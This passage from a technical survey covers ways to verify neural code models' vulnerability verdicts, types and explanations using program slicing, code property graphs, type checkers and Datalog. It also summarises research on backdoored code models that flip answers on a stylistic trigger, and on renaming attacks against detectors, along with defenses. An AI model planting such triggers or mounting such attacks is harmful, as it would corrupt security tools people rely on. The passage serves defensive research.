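In the example, pass 1 takes the shortcut across `tidy` and finds the visitor's input. Pass 2 enters `tidy` and collects the lines that affect its result, but it can't leave through the article page.

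### Code property graphs

A dependence graph shows which statements affect which others, but not the syntax of each statement. A code property graph combines the dependence graph with the syntax tree and the control-flow graph, so one query can use all three. For example, an analyst looking for a buffer overflow can search for an allocation of a certain form (syntax), a path to a write with no bounds check (control flow), and a length that comes from outside the program (data dependence).

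Joern, an open-source analyzer, builds these graphs and runs queries written in CPGQL. One query can find a suspicious path, and another can collect the code that influences it, which produces a slice aimed at one kind of weakness.

### Using a slice to check a prediction

The simplest check is to run the model again on the slice alone. Suppose it classified the handler as vulnerable and gives the same answer for the seven remaining lines. The prediction then didn't depend on the log message, but this is mild support at most, since the model may make the same mistake on those lines both times. If the answer changes, the model was using something outside the slice, which could be an irrelevant line or context that the slicer wrongly removed. Someone has to find out which before the prediction can be accepted or rejected.

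Changing the input can also affect a model's verdict for reasons unrelated to dependence. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes tests of models on code with different whitespace rules from their training data. Removing line breaks alone lowered PDBERT's performance by about 6.9%. A slice also looks different from a complete function, so it helps to run a control that keeps all the code and changes only the formatting, to see whether the verdict still changes.

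Slices can also test a model's explanations. An explanation that attributes the injection to `log = "capped"` on line 7 is wrong, because that line is outside the slice and can't affect `q`. An explanation that attributes it to line 6 is also wrong, but the slice can't rule it out, because being in the slice shows only that a line could affect the value.

Even rejecting a prediction because its cited line falls outside the slice requires a complete slice, and real slicers often don't produce one. Chang and colleagues sliced backward from the failed test assertion for known bugs in open-source projects. Joern's slices contained at least one of the faulty lines for only 21% of the Python bugs and 43% of the Java bugs, while JavaSlicer's did for 76% of the Java bugs. If a model had correctly named the faulty line in one of the Python bugs, a check based on Joern would usually have rejected the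 right answer. A cited line outside the slice is therefore grounds for rejection only when the slicer can handle all the calls and language features involved.

The most informative check is to change code outside the slice and see whether the verdict changes. For example, the edit could rename `log`, delete the `print`, or add a comment saying that the input is safe. None of these edits alters the command sent to the database, so either both versions have the injection or neither does. If the model calls one vulnerable and the other safe, it must be wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without knowing the correct answer. An unchanged verdict shows only that this edit didn't affect the model's answer, which may be wrong for both versions. The prompt should name the weakness and the line, because an edit elsewhere could add or remove a different vulnerability.

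All three checks fail if the slice leaves out a guard. Suppose someone adds the call `require_valid(name)` above line 8. It raises an exception if the name contains anything except letters, but it returns no value, so no data flows from it to `q`. If the slicer ignores exceptions, it also misses the control dependence and drops the call. A model given the slice will then report an injection that can't happen. An explanation that correctly identifies the call as the protection will seem to cite an irrelevant line. Deleting the call will look like a harmless edit, although it removes the protection.

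A slicer that loses track of an alias may create false assurance by keeping a guard and dropping the later line that makes the guard useless. Before relying on a slice, it is worth searching the removed code for calls that can stop the function and for writes through aliases. If either might matter, the result is undecided.

### LLMxCPG: a model that chooses its own slice

*LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) detects vulnerabilities using slices from code property graphs. It has two fine-tuned models with 32 billion parameters each. The first is given the code, but not the type of weakness to look for, and writes CPGQL queries for a source, a sink and the paths between them. Joern runs the queries, finds the other variables on the lines of each path, and slices backward from all of them. The second model classifies the resulting snippet as vulnerable or safe.

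One example is CVE-2011-3359, a buffer overflow in a Linux wireless driver. The code compares an incoming frame's length with the buffer's size, but then writes that many bytes plus an offset. The slicing queries reduce the function from 85 lines to 18. The official fix changes only the condition of that comparison, so the vulnerable and repaired versions would look identical in a slice that left it out.

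Writing the queries is itself difficult. On 1,278 test samples, DeepSeek-v3 produced 132 valid queries, while the query model produced 19 before fine-tuning and 1,278 after. Some bad queries return nothing. For example, DeepSeek searched for calls to `print` with `cpg.call.code("print")`, which finds no match because it compares "print" with the whole call, including its arguments. A system that treats an empty result as "no dangerous path" would give false assurance.

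A valid query can also miss the point. Three security experts examined 50 of the queries:

- In 25 cases, the final verdict was right. The query matched the vulnerability pattern and gave a meaningful path in 19 of them, so six correct verdicts came from slices that fell short.
- In the other 25, the verdict was wrong. Ten queries looked for a different weakness, eight had the right weakness but missed critical context, and seven were correct.

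Most of the wrong verdicts therefore began with a slice that lacked information the classifier needed. The prompt gave the classifier no indication of this, because it describes the snippet as one that may be incomplete but contains all the important context.

The table gives the main results. F1 combines precision and recall into one number: twice their product, divided by their sum.

| Test set | Contents | Code removed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
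|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormAI | C programs written by LLMs | 79% | 81% | 81% | 0.81 |
| PrimeVul | 40 vulnerable and 40 safe functions | 68% | 100% | 45% | 0.62 |
| SVEN | Code from real security fixes | 70% | 56% | 95% | 0.70 |
| ReposVul | 120 samples from 53 projects | 91% | 54% | 70% | 0.61 |
| CVEs from 2025 | 57 vulnerabilities and their patches | Not reported | 59% | 64% | 0.62 |

The training data included other samples from FormAI and PrimeVul, but none from the last three sets. On PrimeVul, the system raised no false alarms but missed 22 of 40 vulnerabilities. On SVEN, it found nearly all the vulnerabilities but also flagged about three quarters of the safe code. A detector that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set, which is higher than LLMxCPG's scores on ReposVul and the 2025 CVEs. LLMxCPG beats several older detectors on SVEN, with an accuracy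 of 60% against 51% for the best of them. This is progress on a hard task, but its verdicts aren't reliable enough to use alone.

Lekssays and colleagues also gave the classifier complete code instead of slices. Accuracy fell from 81% to 68% on FormAI, from 73% to 49% on PrimeVul, and from 60% to 51% on SVEN. These drops probably overstate the benefit of slicing, because the classifier was trained on slices. A fair comparison would need a second classifier trained on complete code. Their system also uses a different decision threshold for each test set, chosen using 20 labeled examples, so anyone applying it to a new project needs to label some code first.

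To test whether irrelevant features affect the verdict, they made four changes that leave a program's meaning intact. The table shows F1 after each.

| Change | FormAI | PrimeVul | SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Remove all comments | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Rename parameters to random tokens | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Insert code that never runs | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Move the function's code into a separate function | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

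Removing comments had no effect because the slices never contained any. Slicing would therefore have helped with the stale comment beside `cache_remove` that misled a model and its LLM judge.

The other results are less reassuring. On SVEN, renaming parameters cut recall from 95% to 70%, so the classifier was relying partly on names. Adding code that never runs cut recall on PrimeVul from 45% to 33%. Moving the code into a new function raised the F1 score on PrimeVul, but precision dropped from 100% to 68%. F1 can therefore stay the same or improve even when many verdicts change, so a robustness test should count the changed verdicts directly.

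According to the description of the experiment, the changes were made to the slices, not to the original functions. If so, the test measures how stable the classifier is, not how well slicing removes distractions. A slicer run after the change could discard inserted code that touches none of the relevant variables, but it couldn't change the names, because it copies the lines it keeps.

### Names and style

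Two other methods address differences in naming and style, which slicing doesn't remove. One averages the model's answers over many random renamings, and the other rewrites all code in a standard style.

Han, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* that renaming identifiers can change a model's prediction. CodeBERT, an early neural model of code, correctly found a defect in a short C function. Renaming two parameters made it classify the function as free of defects, although the defect was still there. Their method, EnBecome, makes 100 copies of the code and changes the characters in about 90% of the identifiers in each, renaming every occurrence of an identifier the same way. The model classifies every copy, and EnBecome uses the majority prediction.

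For defect detection with CodeBERT, voting reduced the average success rate of attacks meant to mislead the model from 42.43% to 9.74%. Accuracy barely changed, from 61.86% to 62.15%, so more than a third of the answers were still wrong. With StarCoder, a larger model, the attack success rate fell from 87% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 50%. Voting takes about 0.7 seconds per sample, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for defenses that retrain the model.

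EnBecome also calculates how many renamed identifiers a verdict can withstand. Let *h* be the number of identifiers, *k* the number that stay visible in each copy, and *r* the number an attacker has renamed. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The chance that a copy shows at least one of the attacker's names is

β = 1 − C(*h* − *r*, *k*) / C(*h*, *k*)

The verdict is safe from *r* renamings if

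*p*_low − β × *p*_high > 0.5

where *p*_low and *p*_high are statistical bounds on the share of copies that receive the winning answer. Take a function with seven identifiers, one of them visible in each copy, and bounds of 0.90 and 0.98. For two renamings, β is 2/7, and the left side is 0.62. For three, β is 3/7, and it drops to 0.48. The guarantee therefore covers two renamings.

On average, the guarantee for defect detection covered 1.63 of 6.55 identifiers per sample. It applies only to changes in names, not to inserted code or a different loop style. The algorithm takes the correct label as an input and gives no guarantee when the vote is wrong, so the average describes a labeled test set. The proof also treats the altered identifiers as hidden, but EnBecome changes `env` to something like `enQv`, which still resembles the original. Strictly, the guarantee applies to a version that hides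 those names completely.

Rewriting code in a standard style needs only one query to the model, but it helps only with the patterns its rules cover. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, studied models that had learned from tampered training data to change their answer when code was written in an unusual style. In one experiment, the style changed the answer 89% of the time. A rule that replaced it with another way of writing the same construct cut this to 7%. A rule for a different construct made no difference, and a rule that happened to impose the harmful style raised the rate to 99%.

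Ye and colleagues also had ten LLMs rewrite the code. Depending on the LLM, this removed the style patterns in 48% to 77% of cases. It worked better on cruder signals, such as odd names and code that never runs, which it removed in 78% to 100% of cases. But an LLM's rewrite may add or remove the vulnerability itself. Fixed rules are safer for a check, and the PDBERT result suggests that the same rules should have been applied to the model's training data.

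For most checks, it makes sense to slice the program first, then rename the remaining variables consistently and ask the model several times. If the answers differ, the verdict is undecided. If they agree, this shows only that variable names and irrelevant lines didn't determine the answer.

### Slices predicted by a model

Conventional slicers need code that parses, and often a complete project. They also work poorly on large programs. Several recent systems therefore use a language model to predict the slice.

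*SLICET5* (He, Wang and Chen, 2025) fine-tunes a small model to write out the slice as text. Such models sometimes invent code. One replaced the identifier `codepoint` with `keta`, and another repeated part of an expression over and over. SliceT5 prevents invented identifiers by allowing only tokens that occur in the input. It also compares the syntax trees of the growing slice and the original, and discards a candidate if their similarity falls. Its successor, *SLICEFORMER* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), adds training on data flow. The model learns, for instance, which statements can swap places without changing any dependence.

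SliceMate runs GPT-4o as three agents. One drafts a slice and fetches more functions as needed, another looks for missing or unnecessary lines, and a third repairs the slice. Chang and colleagues tested it on 2,200 hand-labeled slices.

The table shows how often each system produced exactly the right slice.

| System | Source of the correct answers | Short programs | Harder programs |
|---|---|---|---|
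| SliceT5 | A rule-based slicer | 91% (Java) | 14% (100 unfamiliar LeetCode solutions in Java) |
| SliceFormer | Rule-based slicers | 92% (Java), 83% (Python) | Not reported |
| SliceMate | People | 54% (Java), 69% (Python) | 6% (Java), 2% (Python), in projects averaging 2,106 statements |

GPT-5, which came out in 2025, reached at most 14% on SliceFormer's tests, even with prompts that asked it to reason step by step.

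These percentages aren't directly comparable because the correct answers come from different sources. NS-Slicer, an older learned slicer, matched 86% of the slices that JavaSlicer had produced for short Java programs, the kind of data it was trained on, but only 1.4% of those for the hand-labeled Java programs. Part of the gap arises because people included import statements that rule-based slicers often omit. But a high score against a tool's output mainly shows that the model has learned to imitate the tool, including its mistakes.

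Exact match is also a harsh measure for checking, because an extra line in a slice does little harm. A missing line could be the guard, so recall is the better measure. SliceMate's recall on the large projects was 69% for Python and 68% for Java, so its slices missed nearly a third of the lines they should have included. NS-Slicer reached 79% recall on the large Python projects after further training on the hand-labeled data, but its precision was only 17%. Slices that keep nearly every line rarely omit a guard, but checking explanations against them rejects very few.

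A learned slice is thus itself a neural code prediction. When SliceMate runs without its second agent and repair agent, exact matches on short Python programs fall from 69% to 25%. But the second agent is the same LLM reviewing its own work, so it isn't an external check. Allowing only tokens from the input doesn't guarantee a correct slice either. The SliceT5 paper shows a slice from an ordinary fine-tuned model that contains two unnecessary assignments, both copied exactly from the program.

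Fixed rules can check a learned slice in two steps. First, a text comparison checks that every line of the slice occurs in the original program, in the same order. Then an analyzer checks that, for each line, the slice also includes every definition that can reach the line's variables and every condition that controls whether the line runs. If a model returned lines 1, 2, 3, 8 and 10 of the handler, the second check would fail at line 8, because it uses the definition of `limit` on line 6, which the slice omits. An analyzer that can do this for the whole program might as well compute the slice itself. Learned slicers are more useful for fragments and very large projects, where the analyzer can check the functions it can parse and leave the rest undecided.

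## Testing predicted types and explanations

A tool can test a prediction only if the prediction is a precise statement about the program. "`limit` is an integer" is precise enough because it names a variable and a property that type checkers have rules for. An explanation usually has to be translated into a precise statement first, and the translation partly determines the result. For example, an explanation might say that the search handler caps the limit, "so the value is in range". A tool would confirm this if "in range" means at most 100, but reject it if theLIMIT must be between 0 and 100, because a visitor can send −1.

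### TypeWriter: guess, check, guess again

In Python, type annotations are optional and normally have no effect when the program runs. Gradual type checkers such as Mypy and Pyre look for contradictions in the annotated parts of a program. Pradel, Gousios and colleagues (2019), in *TypeWriter*, combined such a checker with a neural model that ranks the likely types for each missing annotation. Here is a shortened version of their example:

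```python
def find_match(color):
    for candidate in get_colors():
        if color == candidate:
            return color
    return None

def get_colors():
    return ["red", "blue", "green"]
```

The model's guesses, best first, are:

- for `color`: `int`, `str`, `bool`
- for the result of `find_match`: `str`, `Optional[str]` (a string or `None`), `None`
- for the result of `get_colors`: `List[str]`, `List[Any]`, `str`

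TypeWriter then works through them with the checker:

1. It inserts the first guess everywhere. The checker reports that the return type of `find_match` is wrong, since the function can return `None`.
2. It changes that return type to `Optional[str]`. The checker reports another error, because the function returns `color`, which has the annotation `int`.
3. It changes `color` to `str`. The checker reports no errors, and TypeWriter keeps all three types.

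In step 2, the error was about the return value, but the wrong guess was the parameter's type. The type checker therefore rejects a combination of annotations without showing which of them is wrong.

The number of combinations grows quickly. With *n* missing annotations and *k* guesses for each, there are (*k* + 1)^*n*, because TypeWriter can also leave an annotation out. For seven annotations and five guesses, that makes 279,936. Running the checker on all of them would take more than three days at one second each, and it typically needs several seconds per file. TypeWriter therefore searches for the combination with the lowest score:

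score = missing annotations + (*n* + 1) × type errors

In the example *n* is 3, so the penalty is 4 for one type error and 3 for leaving out all three annotations. This weighting ensures that the search never returns a combination that adds type errors. The search changes one annotation at a time and gives priority to changes close to a reported error.

TypeWriter fills in return types before parameter types because Pyre checks a function only if its return type has an annotation. If TypeWriter added parameter types first, some wrong guesses would cause no error because Pyre had skipped the function.

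Pradel and colleagues removed all 346 annotations from 50 files at Facebook and had TypeWriter try to restore them. Its best search added 248 annotations without causing a type error, and 188 of those matched the developers' originals. The other 60, almost a quarter, passed the type checker but differed from the originals. Some of the differences are harmless. For example, `List` is a correct type for a list of strings, though `List[str]` is more informative.

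### What passing the type checker proves

The type `Any` allows every value and every operation, so it always passes:

```python
def find_match(color: Any) -> Any:
```

The annotation `color: Any` also makes the checker less useful. The call `find_match(5)` can never find a match, because the list contains only strings. The checker reports that call as an error with `color: str` but accepts it with `color: Any`.

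In *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?*, Yee and Guha (2023) measured how often predicted types type check. They used three models to add types to 513 JavaScript packages and ran the TypeScript compiler on the results. They counted an annotation as trivial if it was `any`, an array of `any`, or a function type that accepts and returns anything.

| Model | Packages that pass | Files without errors | Trivial annotations in those files | Match with human annotations |
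|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTyper | 21% | 43% | about 60% | 32% |
| LambdaNet | 9% | 25% | about 25% | 42% |
| InCoder | 19% | 69% | about 40% | 27% |

LambdaNet matched human annotations most often but passed the checker least often. It used the fewest trivial types, so its mistakes were more likely to cause an error. InCoder's share of error-free files is high partly because it was set up to annotate only function parameters. The whole-package results are a harsh measure because one wrong annotation makes a package fail.

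Some functions type-check only with `any`, so banning it would not solve the problem. In an example from Yee and Guha, a JavaScript function returns `x + x` and is called once with a number and once with a string. The type `number | string` describes both calls, but TypeScript reports an error inside the function, and only `any` passes. A fair test should count such uses of `any` separately, not as successes or failures.

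*Typilus* (Allamanis, Ducousso and colleagues, 2020) also used a type checker to filter a model's guesses. It defined two types as "neutral" if swapping one for the other causes no type error. For the 70% of symbols where Typilus was most confident, 95% of its predictions were neutral with the human annotation, compared with 60% for an earlier kind of model.

Some of the disagreements were developers' mistakes. In fairseq, a library for training language models, a developer had written `float` where Typilus predicted `int`. In the allennlp library, the annotation gave the type of a single object where the value was a dictionary of such objects. Neither mistake had caused a type error, and both projects accepted corrections. Developers' annotations are therefore an imperfect standard for testing predictions, and *Combining Type Inference and Automated Unit Test Generation for Python* (2025)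 warns that models trained on them can learn wrong types.

A pass confirms only that the annotations cause no new errors under a particular checker, with particular settings, in the code it examined. One way to test whether the checker would catch a wrong prediction is to replace the predicted type with an obviously wrong one. If the checker still reports nothing, it isn't checking that annotation, and the prediction remains untested.

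### Type prediction since 2025

General-purpose LLMs have since outperformed these specialized models. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (Oh, Pradel and Oh, 2026) tested how well several systems could restore the type annotations in 12 Python projects after all of them were removed. The best specialized model, TypeT5, matched the developers' types 69% of the time. Aider, a coding assistant, reached 84% with the LLM GLM-4.7.

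The loop with the checker has also become simpler. In *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025), an LLM annotates the code and Mypy checks it. The system sends any errors back to the LLM for repair and accepts the annotations if there are none. Type rules can also restrict a model while it writes code. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o-Mini's annotations exactly matched the originals in 65% of cases across 6,000 snippets. Matching the developer's annotations is a separate measure from passing the checker. *TypyBench* (2025) scores the two separately, measuring how similar the predicted types are to the originals and how consistent they are across a whole repository. It found that LLMs can predict individual types well and still produce annotations that contradict each other.

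SALT, a system by Oh and colleagues, uses static analysis before asking the LLM for types. It collects evidence about a parameter's type from the values that callers pass and from how the function uses them. If the evidence is precise enough, SALT adds the type without using the LLM. This first pass correctly resolved 27% of the missing annotations, and 95% of the types it added were right. SALT then asks the LLM about functions whose types would help resolve many others.

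With GPT-5.5, SALT matched 93.1% of the developers' types, compared with 92.7% for Aider, at about a quarter of the cost. That test was easier because it removed annotations from only 10% of the files, so the rest of the project kept its annotations. With GLM-4.7 and no annotations to start from, SALT matched 86% of the developers' types.

Static evidence is useful when a name suggests the wrong type. In one project, a caller passes either a `Path` object or `None` to a parameter called `cert`. Aider's LLM had the caller's code in its prompt, but it treated `cert` as a "certificate file path" and predicted a string or `None`. SALT inferred the correct type from the call.

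Evidence from a project's own code can also be too narrow. The `border_style` parameter of one public class accepts either strings or `Style` objects, but the project's code passes only strings, and SALT's analysis inferred `str`. A checker run only on this project would find no conflict, yet an outside user who passes a `Style` object would get a false type error.

To find out how many mismatches a checker can detect, Oh and colleagues took each of SALT's predictions that differed from the developer's type and replaced it with `Any`, which should have removed some alarms if the prediction was causing them. In 71% of cases, the number of alarms didn't change. Exact matching counts all of these predictions as wrong, but the checker accepts them, so neither measure can separate the valid alternatives from the mistakes. Alarm counts can also mislead when comparing tools. SALT and Aider produced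 similar numbers of alarms, but Aider used `Any` as the whole annotation 82% more often, and two thirds of those annotations didn't match the developer's type.

Another way to check a predicted type is to infer it again without a model. *Typify* (2026) presents a tool that infers types from how a Python project uses each value and always gives the same answer for the same code. Agreement between this tool and an LLM is better evidence than agreement between two LLMs, because the tool isn't influenced by names such as `cert`. But the tool and the LLM can still agree on a wrong type if the project uses a value in only a few ways, as with `border_style`.

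### Turning an explanation into logic

Explanations are harder to test than predicted types because they contain several claims and often leave out steps. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini models about a C++ function that searches a string from a given starting index. The loop's condition is `str[i] != 0 && i < len`. In several runs, the model answered that `i < len` keeps the read of `str[i]` within bounds. But C++ evaluates the left side of `&&` first, so the read happens before the test. If the starting index is beyond the end of the string, the function reads outside it. The model's answer implies that the test dominates the read in the control-flow graph, which is false.

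An explanation can also be wrong even though the code it cites exists. Suppose a function returns `x[index]` only if `index < len`, and a model generates the explanation that this test makes the access safe. The explanation fails because the test doesn't exclude a negative index.

Sistla and colleagues cover both kinds of failure with two conditions, where ⇒ means "implies":

CodeSemantics ⇒ AgentClaims

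AgentClaims ⇒ VerificationCondition

The first condition requires the model's claims to be true of the code, and the false claim about the loop violates it. The second requires the claims to be enough to establish the property in question, which the incomplete argument about `index` fails to do.

To check the second condition, they write the claims in Datalog, a language of facts and rules. A program called an engine then works out everything that follows from those facts and rules. In their introductory example, they check whether a short program ever passes a nonzero number to the function `output`. The table shows the facts, with simplified names. Each fact ends with the number of the line it refers to.

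| Line | Program | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `int a = 0;` | `zero(a, 1)` |
| 2 | `int d = 2;` | `nonzero(d, 2)` |
| 3 | `output(d);` | `output(d, 3)` |
| 4 | `int c = a;` | `copy(c, a, 4)` |
| 5 | `output(c);` | `output(c, 5)` |

The rules say that:

- a copy of a variable is zero if the original was zero at an earlier line, and nonzero if the original was nonzero;
- the program is unsafe if it outputs a variable that was nonzero at an earlier line.

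The engine uses `copy(c, a, 4)` and `zero(a, 1)` to derive that `c` is zero at line 4, so the output at line 5 is safe. But `d` is nonzero at line 2 and the program outputs it at line 3, so the engine reports that the program is unsafe.

Suppose the model wrote `zero(d, 2)` by mistake. The engine's reasoning would be valid at each step, but it would find no nonzero output, even though the program outputs 2. Leaving out the fact about `d` would have the same effect. Checking the second condition can't reveal either mistake, because the engine doesn't use the program.

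### What the checks found

The first experiment used 20 bugs from Google in which a program had used an uninitialized value, meaning memory it had never set. A sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs, had already found the errors, so only the explanations needed checking. Gemini 2.0 Flash explained each bug five times, and a human expert judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. To pass the formal check, an explanation had to yield facts showing that a value was uninitialized at one place, flowed to another, and was used there.

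At first, the engine verified only 18 of the 88 valid explanations, mainly because the LLM that translated them into Datalog often left out facts they contained. Repeating the translation five times and merging the results raised the number to 36, including at least one explanation for 13 of the 20 bugs. That count of bugs is the paper's main result, but it gives each bug five chances, and only 41% of the valid explanations passed. With a stronger translator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the engine verified 27 of the 88 in one attempt.

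None of the 12 invalid explanations passed, which is encouraging, but 12 is a small number, and merging translations adds a risk. Sistla and colleagues argue that the formal check will catch any inconsistent facts, but their condition requires only that a complete chain of facts exists. Adding a fact can't break a chain, so an invented data flow could complete one and let a bad explanation pass.

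In the second experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the two code snippets in each of 20 pairs were equivalent. An LLM then described both snippets as Datalog facts, and the engine compared them.

| Correct answer | Model's answer | Engine's answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent | 3 |
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Not equivalent | 3 |
| Equivalent | Not equivalent | Not equivalent | 2 |
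| Not equivalent | Equivalent | Not equivalent | 6 |
| Not equivalent | Not equivalent | Not equivalent | 6 |

The model was wrong about eight pairs, and the engine caught six of those mistakes. In one of the six, the original code set a cache's size only after checking that memory allocation had succeeded, while the new version set it before the check. If the allocation failed, the two versions would leave the size with different values. The model's reasoning relied on the calling function to handle this. The engine found the difference because the assignment depended on the check in only one version.

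In another case, one version called `has_value()` and the other `!IsEmpty()`. The model answered that these always agree, and its answer did not change when it was given their code. The first tests whether a message is present and the second tests whether its size is more than zero, so they can differ when a message is present but empty. The engine caught this mistake only because it treats functions with different names as different, so it would also have reported a difference between two functions that do the same thing under different names.

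This caution explains the engine's own mistakes. It rejected three correct answers, including one about a `switch` statement rewritten as a series of `if` statements. All three of its "equivalent" answers were right, but only 12 of its 17 "not equivalent" answers were. Always answering "not equivalent" would have caught the same six mistakes but rejected six correct answers instead of three. The engine's "not equivalent" answers are therefore best read as undecided.

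### Checking the facts

Sistla and colleagues left the first condition for future work, so no tool compared the facts with the code. A pass therefore shows only that the conclusion follows from what an LLM wrote about the program. The Android driver's harness had the same weakness, because the analyzer's result depended on a limit the LLM assumed.

A pass may not apply to the original explanation. For the uninitialized values, the translator received the source code along with the explanation and was prompted to fill in steps the explanation had skipped, so it could repair a faulty argument without anyone noticing. In the equivalence experiment, the translator wrote its facts mainly from the code, so any mismatch the engine found was between the model's answer and an LLM's second reading of the same code.

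An analyzer could directly check many of these facts, such as where a variable gets its value, whether the value flows to another line, or which branch controls a statement. Sistla and colleagues suggest CodeQL for this. Such a check would help with the stale comment beside `cache_remove`. A translator could turn the model's explanation into three facts: the call frees the entry, the entry flows to the next access, and that access uses it. The engine would accept this chain, but an analyzer with the body of `cache_remove` would reject the first fact and therefore the explanation.

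The explanation narrows the analyzer's search for the bug to a few lines and one path, though the analyzer could also search without it. If the analyzer loses track of an alias or can't see a library's code, the fact is undecided, and so is any explanation that relies on it. Someone still has to compare the facts with the original sentences to check that the translator didn't change the argument.

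### Claims that depend on outside evidence

Some claims depend on more than the code. For example, whether a JSON parser is safe for untrusted input may depend on its documentation, its version and recent security advisories. In *Agentic Interpretation*, Mitchell and Wang (2026) propose organizing such evidence by breaking a security question into smaller claims. An LLM looks for evidence for and against each claim. It grades the evidence on each side as absent, weak or strong.

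In each pair of grades, the first rates the evidence for a claim and the second rates the evidence against it. The pairs form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two values can be combined, here by keeping the higher grade in each position. For example, (weak, absent) and (absent, strong) combine to (weak, strong). This result means that the LLM found evidence both for and against the claim, not that the claim is both true and false.

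The example program handles money transfers. It reads a request with one outside library, verifies the signature with another, and passes the result to a payment function. The libraries' source code is unavailable. The libraries and the security advisory are fictional.

| Claim | First review | After a second search |
|---|---|---|
| The parser produces safe objects | (weak, absent) | (weak, strong) |
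| The signature check works as documented | (strong, absent) | (strong, absent) |
| The signature check covers everything the program relies on | (absent, weak) | (absent, strong) |
| The payment function validates the data it uses | (absent, strong) | (absent, strong) |
| The program as a whole is safe | (absent, weak) | (absent, strong) |

At first, the parser's general documentation provides weak support. The payment function's code then shows that it doesn't validate its input, so a malformed object from the parser could reach it unchecked. The LLM therefore searches for that specific problem and finds an advisory about the parser version in use. This stronger evidence changes the assessment of the whole program.

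The process has to end because grades can only rise, and each side of a claim can rise only twice. This allows four changes per claim, or 28 for the seven claims in the full example. But a mistaken "strong" grade stays in place unless the system has a separate way to correct it. Mitchell and Wang suggest allowing a limited number of corrections or restarting the affected parts of the analysis.

They also propose recording why each piece of evidence deserves trust, on a scale with five levels:

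1. **Model:** only the LLM's judgment supports it.
2. **Located:** there is a specific source.
3. **Applicable:** the source applies to this program and version.
4. **Corroborated:** independent sources agree.
5. **Checked:** a tool, a person or an inspection of the source code has validated it.

A single combined label would be misleading. Suppose an LLM's assessment strongly supports a claim, and a tool's result supports it weakly. Combining the higher strength with the higher level of trust would label the claim "strong, checked", although no tool's result strongly supports it. The solution is to store the strongest evidence at each level of trust, so this claim has strong support at "model" and only weak support at "checked".

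Mitchell and Wang have not yet built or tested the system, and they acknowledge that it can't correct an LLM that consistently misjudges evidence. Only the top level should count as an external check, and only if a tool or a person did the checking, since the LLM may have inspected the source code itself. A claim with strong support at "model" and none at "checked" is still undecided, but a reviewer can check the listed sources.

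## Confirming or rejecting a predicted vulnerability

A tool can test a verdict of "vulnerable" only after the model names the weakness, the suspicious operation and the variables involved, as in "line 12 uses memory that line 9 has freed". The tool then checks how these relate, and a rule fixed in advance determines what happens if its result differs from the model's.

Models often fail to name the correct weakness. Hu and colleagues had four LLMs examine 64 functions with use-after-free bugs, along with the repaired versions. The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, but they identified the correct weakness in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged both versions of one kernel function and cited CVE-2019-6974, which describes a reference-counting bug. Ding and colleagues point out that a CVE entry shows that a kind of vulnerability exists but does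 not show that the code being checked has it.

Hu and colleagues' system, VERA, makes the model fill in a structured record instead of writing prose. For a use-after-free, the record lists each pointer, every operation that allocates, frees or accesses its memory, and the memory's state after each operation. In the `cache_remove` example, the record wrongly lists the call to `cache_remove` as freeing the memory and omits the real calls to `free` further down. VERA finds such errors mostly with fixed syntax checks, and uses an LLM where the meaning of the code matters. An error in the record is a reason to reject the explanation, but the function may still be vulnerable, as it is in this example.

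### GPTScan's four checks

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScan*, applied an early version of this procedure to smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Many of their flaws lie in business logic, for which conventional analyzers have no rules. One example is a pool that gives people shares in return for deposits:

```solidity
if (totalSupply() == 0) {
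    shares = amount;
}
```

In one vulnerability, the first depositor gets one share for each token and can then raise the share price at the expense of later depositors. GPTScan prompts GPT-3.5 with yes-or-no questions to find functions that fit this description. It then prompts the model to identify the variables that hold the deposit, the shares and the total supply, since projects name them differently. Static analysis then checks whether `shares` gets its value from `amount`.

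GPTScan has four such tests:

| Check | What it tests | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow | Whether one value depends on another | The first deposit sets the number of shares |
| Value comparison | Whether a condition compares two values | A transfer takes place without a check of the sender |
| Statement order | Which of two statements runs first | The contract changes balances before it records the rewards earned so far |
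| Call argument | Whether a user can control an argument | A user can influence the price in a token purchase |

The order check makes up for GPT-3.5's trouble with the concept of "before". Without the check, GPT-3.5 could flag a contract as vulnerable even though its developers had already put the statements in the right order.

Sun and colleagues tested GPTScan on Web3Bugs, a set of 72 projects with 48 known flaws. It found 40 of them (83.33% recall) and raised 30 false alarms (57.14% precision). The model initially reported 647 functions, and the static checks removed 426 of them, including three real flaws. That is 65.84% of all reports, though the paper describes the figure as the share of false positives removed. The checks worked best on flaws that depend on execution order. They cut reports of the rewards flaw in the table from 49 to one, but reports of a type of price manipulation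 that depends on data flow fell only from 187 to 114.

GPTScan never returns "undecided", so it can report no vulnerability without having shown that the code is safe. If the model names a variable that doesn't exist, GPTScan reports that there is no vulnerability. If a project doesn't compile, it marks the flaws it can't check as not detected. Across two test sets, it missed 12 flaws, seven of them mainly because its data-flow check ignores aliases.

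### LeanGuard: a protection for every dangerous operation

LeanGuard, a July 2026 system for C and C++ functions, lists the dangerous operations in a function and looks for code that makes each one safe. Zhao, Chen and colleagues designed it to counter a tendency of LLMs that they call premature discharge (*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection*, 2026). For example, a model gives a plausible reason why a pointer is probably not null, and then treats the question as settled.

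LeanGuard describes a function with three lists:

- **Entities** are the things it tracks, such as pointers and buffers.
- **Obligations** are dangerous operations on those entities, each of which needs a protection.
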